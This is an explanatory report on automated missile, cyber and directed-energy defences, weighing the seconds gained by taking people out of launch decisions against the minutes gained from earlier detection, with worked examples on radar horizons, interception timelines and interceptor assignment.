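# Automated defences against hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons: time gained and risks of machine speed

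## What are automated defences, and where do people fit in?

An automated defence is a system that carries out some or all of the steps from detecting an attack to responding to it without waiting for a person at each step. For example, a gun on a warship can find an incoming missile with its own radar and open fire, and security software can cut a laptop off an office network when the laptop starts behaving as though an intruder controlled it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the first automatic air defence system to the Second World War and lists at least 89 countries that have such systems.

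Defenders automate steps mostly because some attacks leave so little time to respond. The time budget is the time between first detection and the last moment a response can still work. When it shrinks to seconds, a defence may have to run at machine speed, too fast for a person to review each action before it takes effect. The central questions are which decisions must be made that fast and what a defender loses when nobody reviews them.

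### Three kinds of fast attack

A hypersonic weapon is a missile that manoeuvres within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, either gliding or under power. At that speed it covers at least 1.5 kilometres every second, so a 1,000-kilometre flight takes about eleven minutes or less. The time budget runs from minutes down to seconds, depending on how early a sensor picks the missile up. (Worry about such missiles is one reason for Golden Dome, the national missile shield that the United States is planning.)

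In a network intrusion, an attacker who gets in with a stolen password may go unnoticed for weeks, then move from the first compromised computer to others within minutes, or within one minute in the fastest cases. A defender who notices the attacker only once this movement starts has about that long to stop the spread.

Directed-energy weapons do damage with a laser beam or microwaves. The beam travels at the speed of light and crosses ten kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second, so the target gets no warning of the shot itself. A laser usually has to stay on one spot for some seconds to burn through, which leaves a little time to react while it is doing damage, but a microwave pulse can disrupt electronics in a small fraction of a second. Directed energy can also be used for defence. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, lists laser weapons among the equipment the Navy has mounted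 on its standard last-ditch defensive gun.

### The steps of a defence

Whatever the attack, the defender goes through roughly the same six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, respond, assess.

One example of missile defence is the destroyer USS Carney, which spent months in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024 while the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired missiles and drones at shipping. When the ship's radar picks up an object, a computer joins the successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and supposed identity. The crew or the computer then has to work out what the object is, largely from its path and speed. The ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, described the decision to fire as a series of questions about whether the missile is inbound, whether it is somewhere the ship can hit it, and whether anyone is still out on deck, where a launch could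 hurt them. If the answers allow it, the ship fires an interceptor (a missile meant to destroy the incoming one), and the crew checks the radar to see whether it needs to fire again. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports Robertson's estimate of nine to 20 seconds for the whole sequence.

A person can intervene at several of these points. An officer can overrule the identification, approve or refuse the launch, and on some systems destroy the interceptor in mid-flight. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) divides an air defence engagement (the use of a weapon against a track) into stages and places human operators at target assessment and launch. If there are several targets, the computer ranks them by itself between those two stages.

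Defence against a cyberattack follows the same steps in the same order. Suppose that at three in the morning a document on an employee's laptop starts a program that copies stored passwords. Monitoring software on the laptop records the event (detect) and links it to a login from an unfamiliar country and a new connection to a file server (track). The activity might be an attack, or it might be an administrator doing maintenance at an odd hour (identify). The defender then chooses whether to cut the laptop off from the network, which is called containment (decide, respond), and looks for the same activity on other machines (assess). An analyst could approve the containment first, or the software could act immediately and an analyst could review the case in the morning, reconnecting the laptop if the containment was a mistake. Being able to reverse a mistake is a large difference from air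 defence, where an aircraft shot down in error is lost.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms usually describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves that action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) distinguish a person's position in the control loop from the machine's intelligence and the task it performs. A landmine and a toaster both use a simple mechanical switch and leave the human out of the loop once somebody has set them going, but they differ in what happens when the switch trips. The same system can also put people in different positions for different tasks, so calling it "autonomous" means little without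 specifying the task.

Usage varies. When a person only approves a target that the machine has picked, Scharre and Horowitz would say the person is *in* the loop, because the machine stops and waits. Bode and Watts say *on* the loop, because they argue that at machine speed the approval shrinks in practice to a brief veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* illustrates the worry with an invented naval officer who is formally in the loop when she approves a strike, but who has time only to read a confidence score of 94 percent and not to ask what the other six percent contains.

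The three terms describe who can stop an action, but give little indication of whether that person has the time or information to do it well. For the hypersonic case, Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend that machines wait for consent by default, except when almost no time remains, because an operator who has to say yes stays engaged with the problem. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, according to Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, requires neither an in-the-loop nor an on-the-loop arrangement.

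### Operating modes of Aegis, Phalanx and counter-rocket guns

Navies have let machines fire by themselves for more than forty years. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence, first went to sea on USS Coral Sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, then assess whether they were destroyed, all on its own. SIPRI says it identifies a threat by whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is going. Phalanx engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so at that rate somebody must reload it after about 20 seconds of fire.

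In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, called it the gun's first use in that conflict. According to an older U.S. Navy fact sheet, the Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically but keeps a human in the loop for small boats and helicopters, which are slower and presumably easier to confuse with something harmless.

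Aegis, which the US Navy first fielded in 1983, is a much larger system that connects a ship's radar to all its main weapons. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings. In manual, people carry out each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person makes the decision. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person must still act before anything fires. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, which means the computer fires at whatever meets its conditions unless somebody stops it. The captain can mix these settings through "doctrine statements", rules the crew writes and tests in advance, such as Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft. These statements are an early example of a pre-authorised envelope, which is a set of actions, with limits, that an accountable person approves in advance for a machine to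 take by itself.

Scharre watched a crew at the Navy's training centre run simulated shots in each setting. Manual took well under a minute, Semi-Auto less than half that, and Auto-Special a few seconds. An officer kept a hand on a key that physically disables the weapons, and turned it back as soon as each missile launched. In another run, the crew let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile it had fired in flight.

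The crew faced single targets and knew they were coming, so the timings probably make manual control look better than it is. Even so, they suggest that automation does more than save seconds per shot. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, was content to handle one or two missiles by hand. He worried about a watch of ten or twelve people facing several cruise missiles from different directions while also directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter. Auto-Special is meant for that situation, in which people miss things.

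The US Army adapted Phalanx, a gun that can engage targets automatically at sea, to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs on land. It sent this version, called C-RAM, to Iraq in 2005. Soldiers under such fire have seconds to take cover, yet *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) describes a human operator "certifying the target". The land version therefore had a person in the loop, even though the time to respond was as short as at sea. The most likely explanation seems to be that, as SIPRI notes, the risks of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target are higher on land.

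### Rules, optimisation and learned models

People now call all of this AI, but the term covers at least three different things. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Claims about the speed of one kind often don't apply to another either.

Fixed rules are conditions that a person wrote down. Phalanx's three criteria are rules, and so is traditional target recognition, which checks whether a radar or sound signature matches one in a stored library. Rules save time because a computer can check a few numbers almost instantly. The British Rapier system took six seconds from detection to launch. But rules are also rigid, and SIPRI reports that library-matching software makes significantly more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

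Optimisation means searching many possible actions for the one that scores best on a stated goal. If eight missiles are approaching a ship that has eight interceptors, one for each, there are 40,320 ways to pair them. With twelve of each, there are about 479 million. A person under fire will pick a reasonable pairing, while a program can find a near-best one in moments. This matters most in large attacks. However, optimisation doesn't establish whether the tracks are really missiles, so if an airliner has been misidentified as one, the program will assign an interceptor to it.

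Learned models get their behaviour from training on examples. They speed up identification where nobody knows how to write the rule, such as picking out a vehicle in a drone's video or an intruder in millions of log entries. An agent, which is software now typically built on a language model, goes further by choosing and carrying out a series of actions toward a goal, such as investigating a security alert and then isolating the computer concerned. It is hard to predict what learned models will do with inputs unlike their training examples, and SIPRI found in 2017 that, for this reason, their use in target recognition had not got beyond experiments. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine, though it says nobody has fielded a weapon that handles every step from goal to strike on its own. Americans for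 Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) identifies the new problem as this spread of modern machine learning into a wider range of situations than the older, tightly bounded systems faced.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Each of these systems can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the system treats something harmless or friendly as an attack. In a missed attack, it fails to detect a real attack or treats it as harmless.

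Most detectors produce something like a score for how threatening an object looks, and act when the score passes a threshold. Since some harmless objects look threatening and some attacks look harmless, no threshold separates them perfectly. In a made-up example, a system tracks 1,000 objects, of which ten are missiles and the rest are harmless aircraft. With a strict threshold, it might fire at eight of the missiles and five of the aircraft. With a threshold low enough to catch all ten missiles, it might also fire at 40 aircraft, so four out of five shots would be mistakes. Real attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic, so even a detector that correctly ignores about 96 percent of harmless aircraft can end up firing mostly at harmless ones. Similarly, a crew that widens the speed limits on Phalanx will catch more unusual missiles but also more things that aren't missiles.

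Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the defender needs better information, which often takes more time to get. It may require a few more seconds of radar data, a radio call to the aircraft or a phone call to the administrator. Identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves, is quicker but can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't respond could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken radio.

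A human reviewer can also provide better information, and makes different mistakes from the machine. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Center for a New American Security, emphasises that different people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, whereas many copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. If the systems are also tightly linked, one failure can set off the next before anybody understands the first.

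Human review can still fail. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to SIPRI, Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, mistook it for a fighter descending to attack. Some review can happen long before the shot. A captain who approves doctrine statements months ahead has time to consider every situation the crew can imagine. The situations nobody imagined still need a person on the spot, and they take the longest to recognise.

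## How much time does a defender have against a hypersonic missile?

The time a crew has to respond depends as much on a missile's height as on its speed, because height affects how far away the missile is detected. A fast missile detected 700 kilometres away leaves more time than a slow one detected at 25 kilometres.

### Gliders and hypersonic cruise missiles

*Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024) distinguishes two types of hypersonic weapon. A rocket carries a glide vehicle to high altitude, where the vehicle separates and glides to its target without power. A hypersonic cruise missile also needs a rocket to get up to speed, but an air-breathing engine then powers its flight. China's DF-17 carries a glide vehicle, and Russia's Zircon is a cruise missile.

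Ballistic missiles can be just as fast as hypersonic ones. A rocket throws the warhead upward, gravity brings it down, and if the range is more than a few hundred kilometres, it passes Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) on the way. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) calls the word "hypersonic" ambiguous for this reason. The clearer difference is the path. A ballistic warhead on an efficient 10,000-kilometre trajectory climbs to about 1,500 kilometres, where only gravity acts on it, so a computer can work out roughly where it will land from a short stretch of its path. A glider can turn, and at Mach 5 to Mach 10 it flies at an altitude of about 28 to 38 kilometres.

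Flying low hides the glider behind the curve of the Earth for longer and keeps it below the altitudes at which some of the best interceptors work. According to Wright and Tracy, the American interceptors that hit warheads in space cannot work below about 100 kilometres, and THAAD, an army system for the upper edge of the atmosphere, cannot work below about 40. That leaves systems such as Patriot, which protects an area a few tens of kilometres in radius. A defender may therefore track a glider for minutes before it comes within range.

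A missile that manoeuvres makes it hard to choose an interception point early and is harder to hit in the final chase. To hit its target reliably, an interceptor generally needs two to three times the target's sideways acceleration, and the acceleration it can manage grows with the square of its speed. Using estimates of mass and lift for the newest Patriot interceptor and an American glider design, Wright and Tracy found that the interceptor has to be about as fast as the glider. They estimate the interceptor's speed at Mach 6. A glider that begins its final dive faster than about Mach 10 would stay above Mach 6 for much of the dive and could probably dodge the interceptor, however quickly the crew decided to fire.

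Turning also slows the glider. It has to roll so that part of its lift pulls sideways. That leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks into thicker air, where drag is greater.

### The radar horizon

A radar on the ground or on a ship cannot detect a missile that is below its horizon. The distance at which a missile comes into view is approximately

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*<sub>radar</sub> + √*h*<sub>target</sub>)

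with *d* in kilometres and both heights in metres. The geometry of a round Earth gives 3.57 in place of 4.12. Radio waves bend slightly downward in air, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is, which raises the figure to 4.12.

In an illustrative case, a radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a cruise missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 0.3 kilometres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. At 1 kilometre per second, it arrives in 28 seconds.

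A glider at 30 kilometres altitude clears the same radar's horizon at about 730 kilometres. At 2 kilometres per second (between Mach 6 and Mach 7), it needs about six minutes to arrive. Although the glider is nearly seven times as fast as the slower cruise missile, it leaves the defender four times as long. The true horizon is probably somewhat closer, because the thin air at that height bends radio waves less. With no bending, it would be about 630 kilometres.

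The horizon sets only an upper limit on detection range, because the radar also needs a strong enough echo. According to the National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998), detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how large the target appears to a radar. A radar that could detect an object with a cross-section of one square metre at 475 kilometres would detect one with a hundredth of that cross-section at only 150 kilometres. For gliders at 30 to 40 kilometres altitude, Wright and Tracy assume detection at about 400 kilometres or more.

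### What remains for deciding

The National Research Council's method allows a reaction time after detection for the steps up to launch, and then the interceptor has to reach the glider. If they meet 40 kilometres away after the interceptor has flown for 27 seconds, its average speed is about 1.5 kilometres per second, between Wright and Tracy's estimates for the older and newer versions of Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor. Subtracting those 27 seconds from the glider's flight time between detection and interception gives the time available before launch.

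| Radar first detects the glider at | Glider's flight to the meeting point | Interceptor's flight | Left before launch | Share taken by a 10-second human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 km | about 345 s | 27 s | about 320 s | 3% |
| 400 km | 180 s | 27 s | 153 s | 7% |
| 150 km | 55 s | 27 s | 28 s | 36% |

In the first two cases, the defence loses almost nothing if a person takes ten seconds to approve the launch. The crew could take a minute to identify the object, try to contact it by radio, and still fire as soon as the glider came within range.

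In the third case, the decision takes up much more than 36 percent of the time the person has, because tracking and identification also have to fit into the 28 seconds. If those steps use 20 seconds, a ten-second decision is two seconds late. That delay doesn't by itself rule out an interception, but each second brings the meeting point nearly a kilometre closer to whatever the crew is defending.

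These figures assume constant speed and a straight approach. A real glider slows as it flies and dives at the end, which adds some time. It may also turn, which adds more time but makes the crew less sure of its target.

### The second shot

A few seconds can matter more if the first interceptor misses, because they may leave time for a second shot. Suppose each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of destroying a glider, a figure chosen only for illustration. One shot would let 40 percent of gliders through, while two would let 16 percent through, as long as the second doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

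If the first interceptor in this example misses at 40 kilometres, the defence needs perhaps five seconds to establish that the glider is still flying, and the glider covers ten kilometres in that time. A second interceptor launched immediately meets the glider about 13 kilometres out. If a person takes ten seconds to approve the second launch, they meet about 4 kilometres out, two seconds before impact, which is probably too late to be useful.

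Late approval of the first shot also brings both meeting points closer to the defender. In the 150-kilometre case, if tracking and identification use up all 28 seconds and a person then takes ten more to approve the shot, the first meeting point moves in from 40 kilometres to about 31, and the second from 13 to 9.

Detecting the glider earlier doesn't lengthen the interval after a miss, because the miss happens at 40 kilometres either way. It does give the crew time to decide beforehand whether to fire again. With five minutes available, an officer can approve one launch and a second if the first misses, which is a small pre-authorised envelope. The crew can also fire two interceptors together. In this example that would waste the second interceptor 60 percent of the time, and a defender who is short of interceptors may not be able to spare it.

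### Do hypersonic weapons leave less warning than ballistic missiles?

Binsanqoor (2025), who works for the Emirati arms maker EDGE, writes in *Rebalancing Hypersonic Advantage* that hypersonic weapons "compress engagement timelines from minutes to seconds", a common view. His own example, however, is a missile that covers 500 kilometres in about five minutes.

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, tested the claim for long ranges with a computer model they first published in 2020. They compared simulated flights of a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass, launched on the same type of rocket. The glider's characteristics came from tests of the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, partly through Acton's (2015) analysis in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*. They simulated the ballistic warhead on both the usual high arc, which gets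 the most range out of a rocket, and a depressed trajectory, which is lower and shorter but gives up some range or payload.

The glider took about 25 minutes to travel from western Russia to the eastern United States, and the warhead on the high arc took about 30. The warhead on the depressed trajectory arrived before both. A glider has a shorter path than the high arc, but drag slows it throughout the glide. In the model, a glider that began at 6 kilometres per second had lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres. The warhead on the depressed trajectory also takes a short path but spends most of the flight above the atmosphere.

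Tracy and Wright also trace the claim of shorter warning to 2019, when the head of US Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, depending on its launch point. They object that the closer launch point accounts for the difference. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine near the American coast would also arrive much sooner.

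Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonics research, accepted the arithmetic but rejected the comparison, arguing in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021) that nobody builds these weapons to reach an intercontinental target five or ten minutes sooner. He saw their value in manoeuvre, which makes them hard to intercept, and in regional wars, where they can cut a flight of two hours or more to 10–20 minutes. Tracy replied that manoeuvre adds little against the United States, because Russia or China could already overwhelm its defences by firing more missiles than it has interceptors. White agreed that those defences could not stop an all-out strike, but regional defences are supposed to stop regional attacks.

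In a Defense News column, *In support of US hypersonic system development*, Boyd (2021) also objected that the model covered only long-range weapons. Boyd added that an aircraft can launch a shorter-range weapon on a fairly small rocket, which makes the launch harder to detect.

White's two-hour figure is for bombers and subsonic cruise missiles, so the regional case needs a separate comparison with ballistic missiles. By a rough calculation, a ballistic missile takes about eight minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, as does a glider averaging 2 kilometres per second. But the ballistic missile climbs to around 250 kilometres, so a radar near the target could have it above the horizon for most of the flight. The glider would be above the horizon for the last 730 kilometres at most. With only that radar, the defender gets roughly two minutes less warning of the glider. The loss comes from the glider's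 lower path, not from extra speed, and an early report from another sensor could make up for it.

### Can satellites follow a glider?

Warning satellites were built to detect heat from the very bright exhaust of a rocket launch, and a long-range glider needs a rocket as large as a ballistic missile's. The dispute is about what happens after the rocket burns out, when the satellites have only the glider's hot surface to follow.

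Tracy and Wright calculated that the glider's surface would be bright enough for both generations of American warning satellite. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, repeated the calculation with a detailed simulation of the airflow and got far lower values. In the wavelengths that the older Defense Support Program satellites use, they found about 3 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of brightness in one direction) instead of 43, below the roughly 20 those satellites need. In the wider band that suits the newer Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS, they found about 22 instead of 370, still above the estimated threshold of 6. They attributed the differences to two errors by Tracy and Wright, who had the glider meeting the air at the wrong angle and used a heating formula that overestimates temperature in these conditions.

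Tracy and Wright responded in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission* (2023). They accepted much of the new data and pointed out that 22 is still well above 6. They also noted that Niu and colleagues had earlier simulated the same glider and got about 100 in conditions where Candler and Leyva got 18. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

Both sides expect SBIRS to detect a fast, long-range glider. Detection of slower regional weapons is less certain. Candler and Leyva found that a glider's brightness falls roughly in line with its speed, and Tracy and Wright concede that the lower estimates could matter near Mach 5. The 2-kilometre-per-second glider in the worked example is not much faster than that.

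White told Breaking Defense that detecting a hypersonic missile doesn't mean a defender can shoot it down or determine where it will land. Even on Tracy and Wright's original, more favourable figures, a glider that SBIRS can no longer detect could still travel up to 200 kilometres sideways, threatening an area about the size of Pennsylvania. A warning that broad is enough to put crews on alert and send some people to shelter, but a Patriot battery can't use it to choose where to intercept the glider.

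### Interceptions in Ukraine and the Middle East

Combat provides some evidence, but much of it concerns missiles that not everyone classes as hypersonic. Russia calls its air-launched Kinzhal hypersonic, while Wright and Tracy class it as a ballistic missile that steers with fins as it re-enters the atmosphere. In May 2023 Ukraine said that a Patriot had shot one down near Kyiv, and the Pentagon later confirmed it. The Kinzhal probably qualifies as hypersonic for the last part of its flight if the term covers anything that manoeuvres in the atmosphere above Mach 5, but not if the weapon has to fly that way for most of its route.

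Zircon better fits the term "hypersonic missile", since it is a cruise missile with a reported speed of Mach 6 to 8. The Polish Geekweek report *NATO dotrzymało słowa, Ukraina strąciła wszystkie superpociski Rosji* describes an attack in which Ukraine intercepted every missile over Kyiv, including Zircons.

Interception rates were very different in other attacks. Militarnyi's *Zelensky* reports the Ukrainian president's figure of 60 percent for the ballistic missiles in one attack on Kyiv. Euronews' *Air force* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted none in an attack in July 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, which at a rate of 8 percent implies that Russia fired about 325. All of these figures come from Ukrainian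 officials or from analysis of their data, and the 8 percent rate combines the two kinds of missile, so it can't show whether the hypersonic ones were harder to hit.

The Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) says that defenders have only minutes or seconds to detect and intercept a ballistic missile. But limited time alone doesn't easily explain an interception rate that swings between zero and 100 percent, because the missiles' speed presumably changed little from one attack to the next. The supply and position of Patriot interceptors probably explain more. A battery protects a small area, and missiles aimed outside it count in the total even though nobody could have shot at them, however quickly they decided.

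The label "hypersonic" is even more doubtful for missiles in the Middle East. *Accelerating Solutions to Defend Against Hypersonic Threats* (2024), a student paper from the University of Southern California, notes that Iran has unveiled two missiles that it claims are hypersonic. In September 2024 the Houthis fired what they called a hypersonic missile at central Israel and said it had covered 2,040 kilometres in eleven and a half minutes, which is about how long an ordinary ballistic missile would take. Israel's military said an interceptor had hit the missile but not fully destroyed it. Neither this missile nor the Kinzhal is a good test of defences against a glider that turns in mid-flight.

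### Seconds from automation and minutes from sensors

A glider travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 20 kilometres in ten seconds. Taking the person out of the launch decision, which saves ten seconds, therefore gains a defender as much time as detecting the glider 20 kilometres further away. Detecting it at 400 kilometres instead of 150 gains 125 seconds, and detecting it at 730 gains 290. Changes to the launch decision could not gain that much, because in the 150-kilometre case they could save at most 28 seconds.

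The simplest way to detect a glider earlier is to put a second radar closer to the attacker. A ship stationed 200 kilometres up the glider's path could add as much as 100 seconds of warning. Another way is cueing, which uses one sensor's detection to point another. A radar searching the whole sky puts little energy into any one patch, whereas a cued radar can concentrate on the right one. Range again grows only with the fourth root of the energy, so doubling it takes sixteen times as much.

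A defender can also launch an interceptor before its own radar has detected the missile. In the supplement to their paper, Wright and Tracy describe "launch-on-remote", in which a ship fires using tracking data from a radar further forward. Satellites that tracked gliders precisely enough could allow this over a much larger area. The United States has been developing such satellites under the name Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS).

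Wright and Tracy doubt that the HBTSS satellites are essential. They argue that ground radars already detect these gliders far enough away for Patriot-type interceptors, so better interceptors should come first. Part of their evidence is a Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships manage without the satellites, which is weak evidence. Their estimate that radar can detect a glider at 400 kilometres is a better argument. At that distance the crew has two and a half minutes, and the interceptor's range limits the defence. If the radar detects the glider only at 150 kilometres, satellite tracking would be far more useful than they suggest.

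The tracking satellites are closer to completion than the new interceptor, but neither is ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Missile Defense Agency awarded the HBTSS contracts in January 2021 and planned to have two prototypes in orbit by 2023, but they launched in February 2024. Wright and Tracy describe the full system as many hundreds of satellites in low orbit, so two prototypes can follow a glider only part of the time. The Glide Phase Interceptor, meant to hit gliders before their final dive, is further off. According to the student paper, its expected date slipped from 2028 to 2035, while Congress was pressing for the end of 2029. In 2026, defenders still depend mainly on older warning satellites, radars placed well forward, and interceptors that work only in the last few tens of kilometres.

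The two approaches also overlap. A satellite track is useful only if it reaches the ship within seconds, and relaying coordinates by voice over a radio would lose much of the time gained. Computers have to combine the satellite and radar data, update the track as the glider turns, and point the next radar. Automating that work can give a crew minutes while leaving the decision to fire with people. Automating the launch saves much less time, and the saving matters mainly when detection comes late, when the first shot misses, or when so many missiles arrive together that a crew can't spend ten seconds on each.

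## Which missile-defence decisions would be handed to machines?

Shooting down a missile involves at least five decisions: whether a bright spot on a sensor is a missile launch, whether an object in flight is a warhead or a decoy, which interceptor should go after which missile, when to fire, and whether the defender may fire at all.

Once somebody has supplied the inputs, a computer can calculate which interceptors to use and when to fire them. Recognising a launch or a warhead requires judgement from incomplete evidence, which a machine can do faster than a person but not always better. Deciding whether the defender may fire requires authority. A computer can check that a shot meets certain conditions, but a person has to choose those conditions and answer for the result.

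Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would have to make all five decisions against far more missiles than a single ship or Patriot battery faces. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein (2026), told the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* that it would combine existing and new sensors and interceptors into one "system of systems", at a cost of about $185 billion through 2035. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* describes the planned command-and-control software as a "glue layer" that would sit on top of the software that already runs individual weapons.

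### Is it a launch, and is it a warhead?

Satellites can detect an intercontinental missile by the heat of its exhaust about 30 to 45 seconds after launch, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korean missiles. Computers then need another 15 to 20 seconds of data to estimate the missile's path well enough to aim an interceptor.

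At that point, the launch might still be a space rocket, a shorter-range missile or a deception. The physicists use "decision time" for any further seconds the defender spends ruling these out and checking that its own equipment is working. A person might remember that a country had announced a satellite launch for that morning, while a computer could use that information only if somebody had entered it.

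Telling warheads from decoys is hard even when the defender has time. After the engines burn out, a warhead from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes on its way to the United States. With no air to slow it down, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead, and an attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for this phase. If, for illustration, ten missiles each released a warhead and five convincing balloons, the defender would face 60 objects and have too few interceptors to fire one at each.

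The Pentagon hopes AI can help. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that in September it asked companies for software to combine data from many sensors, conceding that "existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". A learned model might notice small differences in how objects tumble or cool that a person would miss. But it needs good examples to learn from, and the American Physical Society points out that the defender is unlikely to know an enemy's decoys in detail. A person with 20 minutes and the same data probably wouldn't do better. The case for giving machines this judgement is therefore reasonable, even though there is little reason yet to expect them to judge correctly.

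### Which interceptor takes which missile?

Once the defender has a list of missiles, it has to divide its interceptors among them. This is the assignment problem, and the usual goal is to minimise

expected damage = *V*<sub>1</sub>*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sub>2</sub> + …

with one term for each missile. *V* is the value of whatever the missile is heading for, and *Q* is the chance that the missile gets past every interceptor sent against it. If two interceptors go after the same missile and have chances *p* and *q* of destroying it, then *Q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), as long as they don't fail for the same reason.

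Suppose that two missiles are heading for places of equal value. Interceptor A would destroy missile 1 with a chance of 0.8 and missile 2 with a chance of 0.6. For interceptor B the chances are 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to use both interceptors:

| Plan | Chance missile 1 gets through | Chance missile 2 gets through | Expected hits on the defended side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at missile 1, B at missile 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
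| A at missile 2, B at missile 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both at missile 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Both at missile 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

The best plan is to fire A at missile 2 and B at missile 1, even though A has a better chance of hitting missile 1, because B is nearly useless against missile 2. If the targets are swapped, one missile gets through on average.

An officer who checked the best plan one pairing at a time would see interceptor A assigned to the missile it is less likely to hit, and might reasonably switch it. That would raise the expected number of incoming missiles that hit their targets from 0.7 to 1.0. A person can't usefully approve single pairings without working through the whole plan, and plans soon get too big for that. With twenty missiles and one interceptor for each, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them every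 second would need 77 years.

Standard methods find the best one-to-one pairing in thousands of steps, without checking every possibility. If several interceptors can go after the same missile, the number of plans rises to about 10<sup>26</sup>, and no known method is quick in every case, so a program may have to accept a plan that is only close to the best. In SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), Rob Mitrevski of L3Harris, which makes missile-tracking satellites, identified this matching of interceptors to targets as a critical use of AI. The core of the task is optimisation, though, and doesn't need a learned model.

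People have to choose the target values in the formula before an attack. If missile 1 is heading for something worth three times as much as missile 2's target, the best plan is to fire both interceptors at missile 1 and none at missile 2. The program then leaves missile 2's target undefended because of a number somebody entered earlier. The calculation doesn't help choose that number, and nobody could sensibly weigh a city against an air base during an attack. Setting the values may well matter more than any approval people give on the day.

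### Why interceptors in orbit can't wait

Golden Dome is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile while its engines are still burning. At that stage the missile is bright and hasn't yet released its decoys. But powered flight lasts only about three to five minutes for most intercontinental missiles, and less for some.

North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 missile burns for about 170 seconds. The American Physical Society assumes that satellites detect it 30 seconds after launch and that the defence can aim 15 seconds later. An interceptor has to hit the missile by about 165 seconds after launch, before the warhead is moving fast enough to reach the United States. If the defence fires as soon as it can aim, the interceptor has 120 seconds to get there. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, which gives the interceptor about 220 seconds.

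Any time a person takes to decide comes out of the interceptor's flight. It then reaches less far, so the defender needs more interceptors in orbit to be sure that one is always close enough. The number is already large, because satellites keep moving and most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The study estimates how many interceptors the defence would need:

| Attack | Firing at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
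|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
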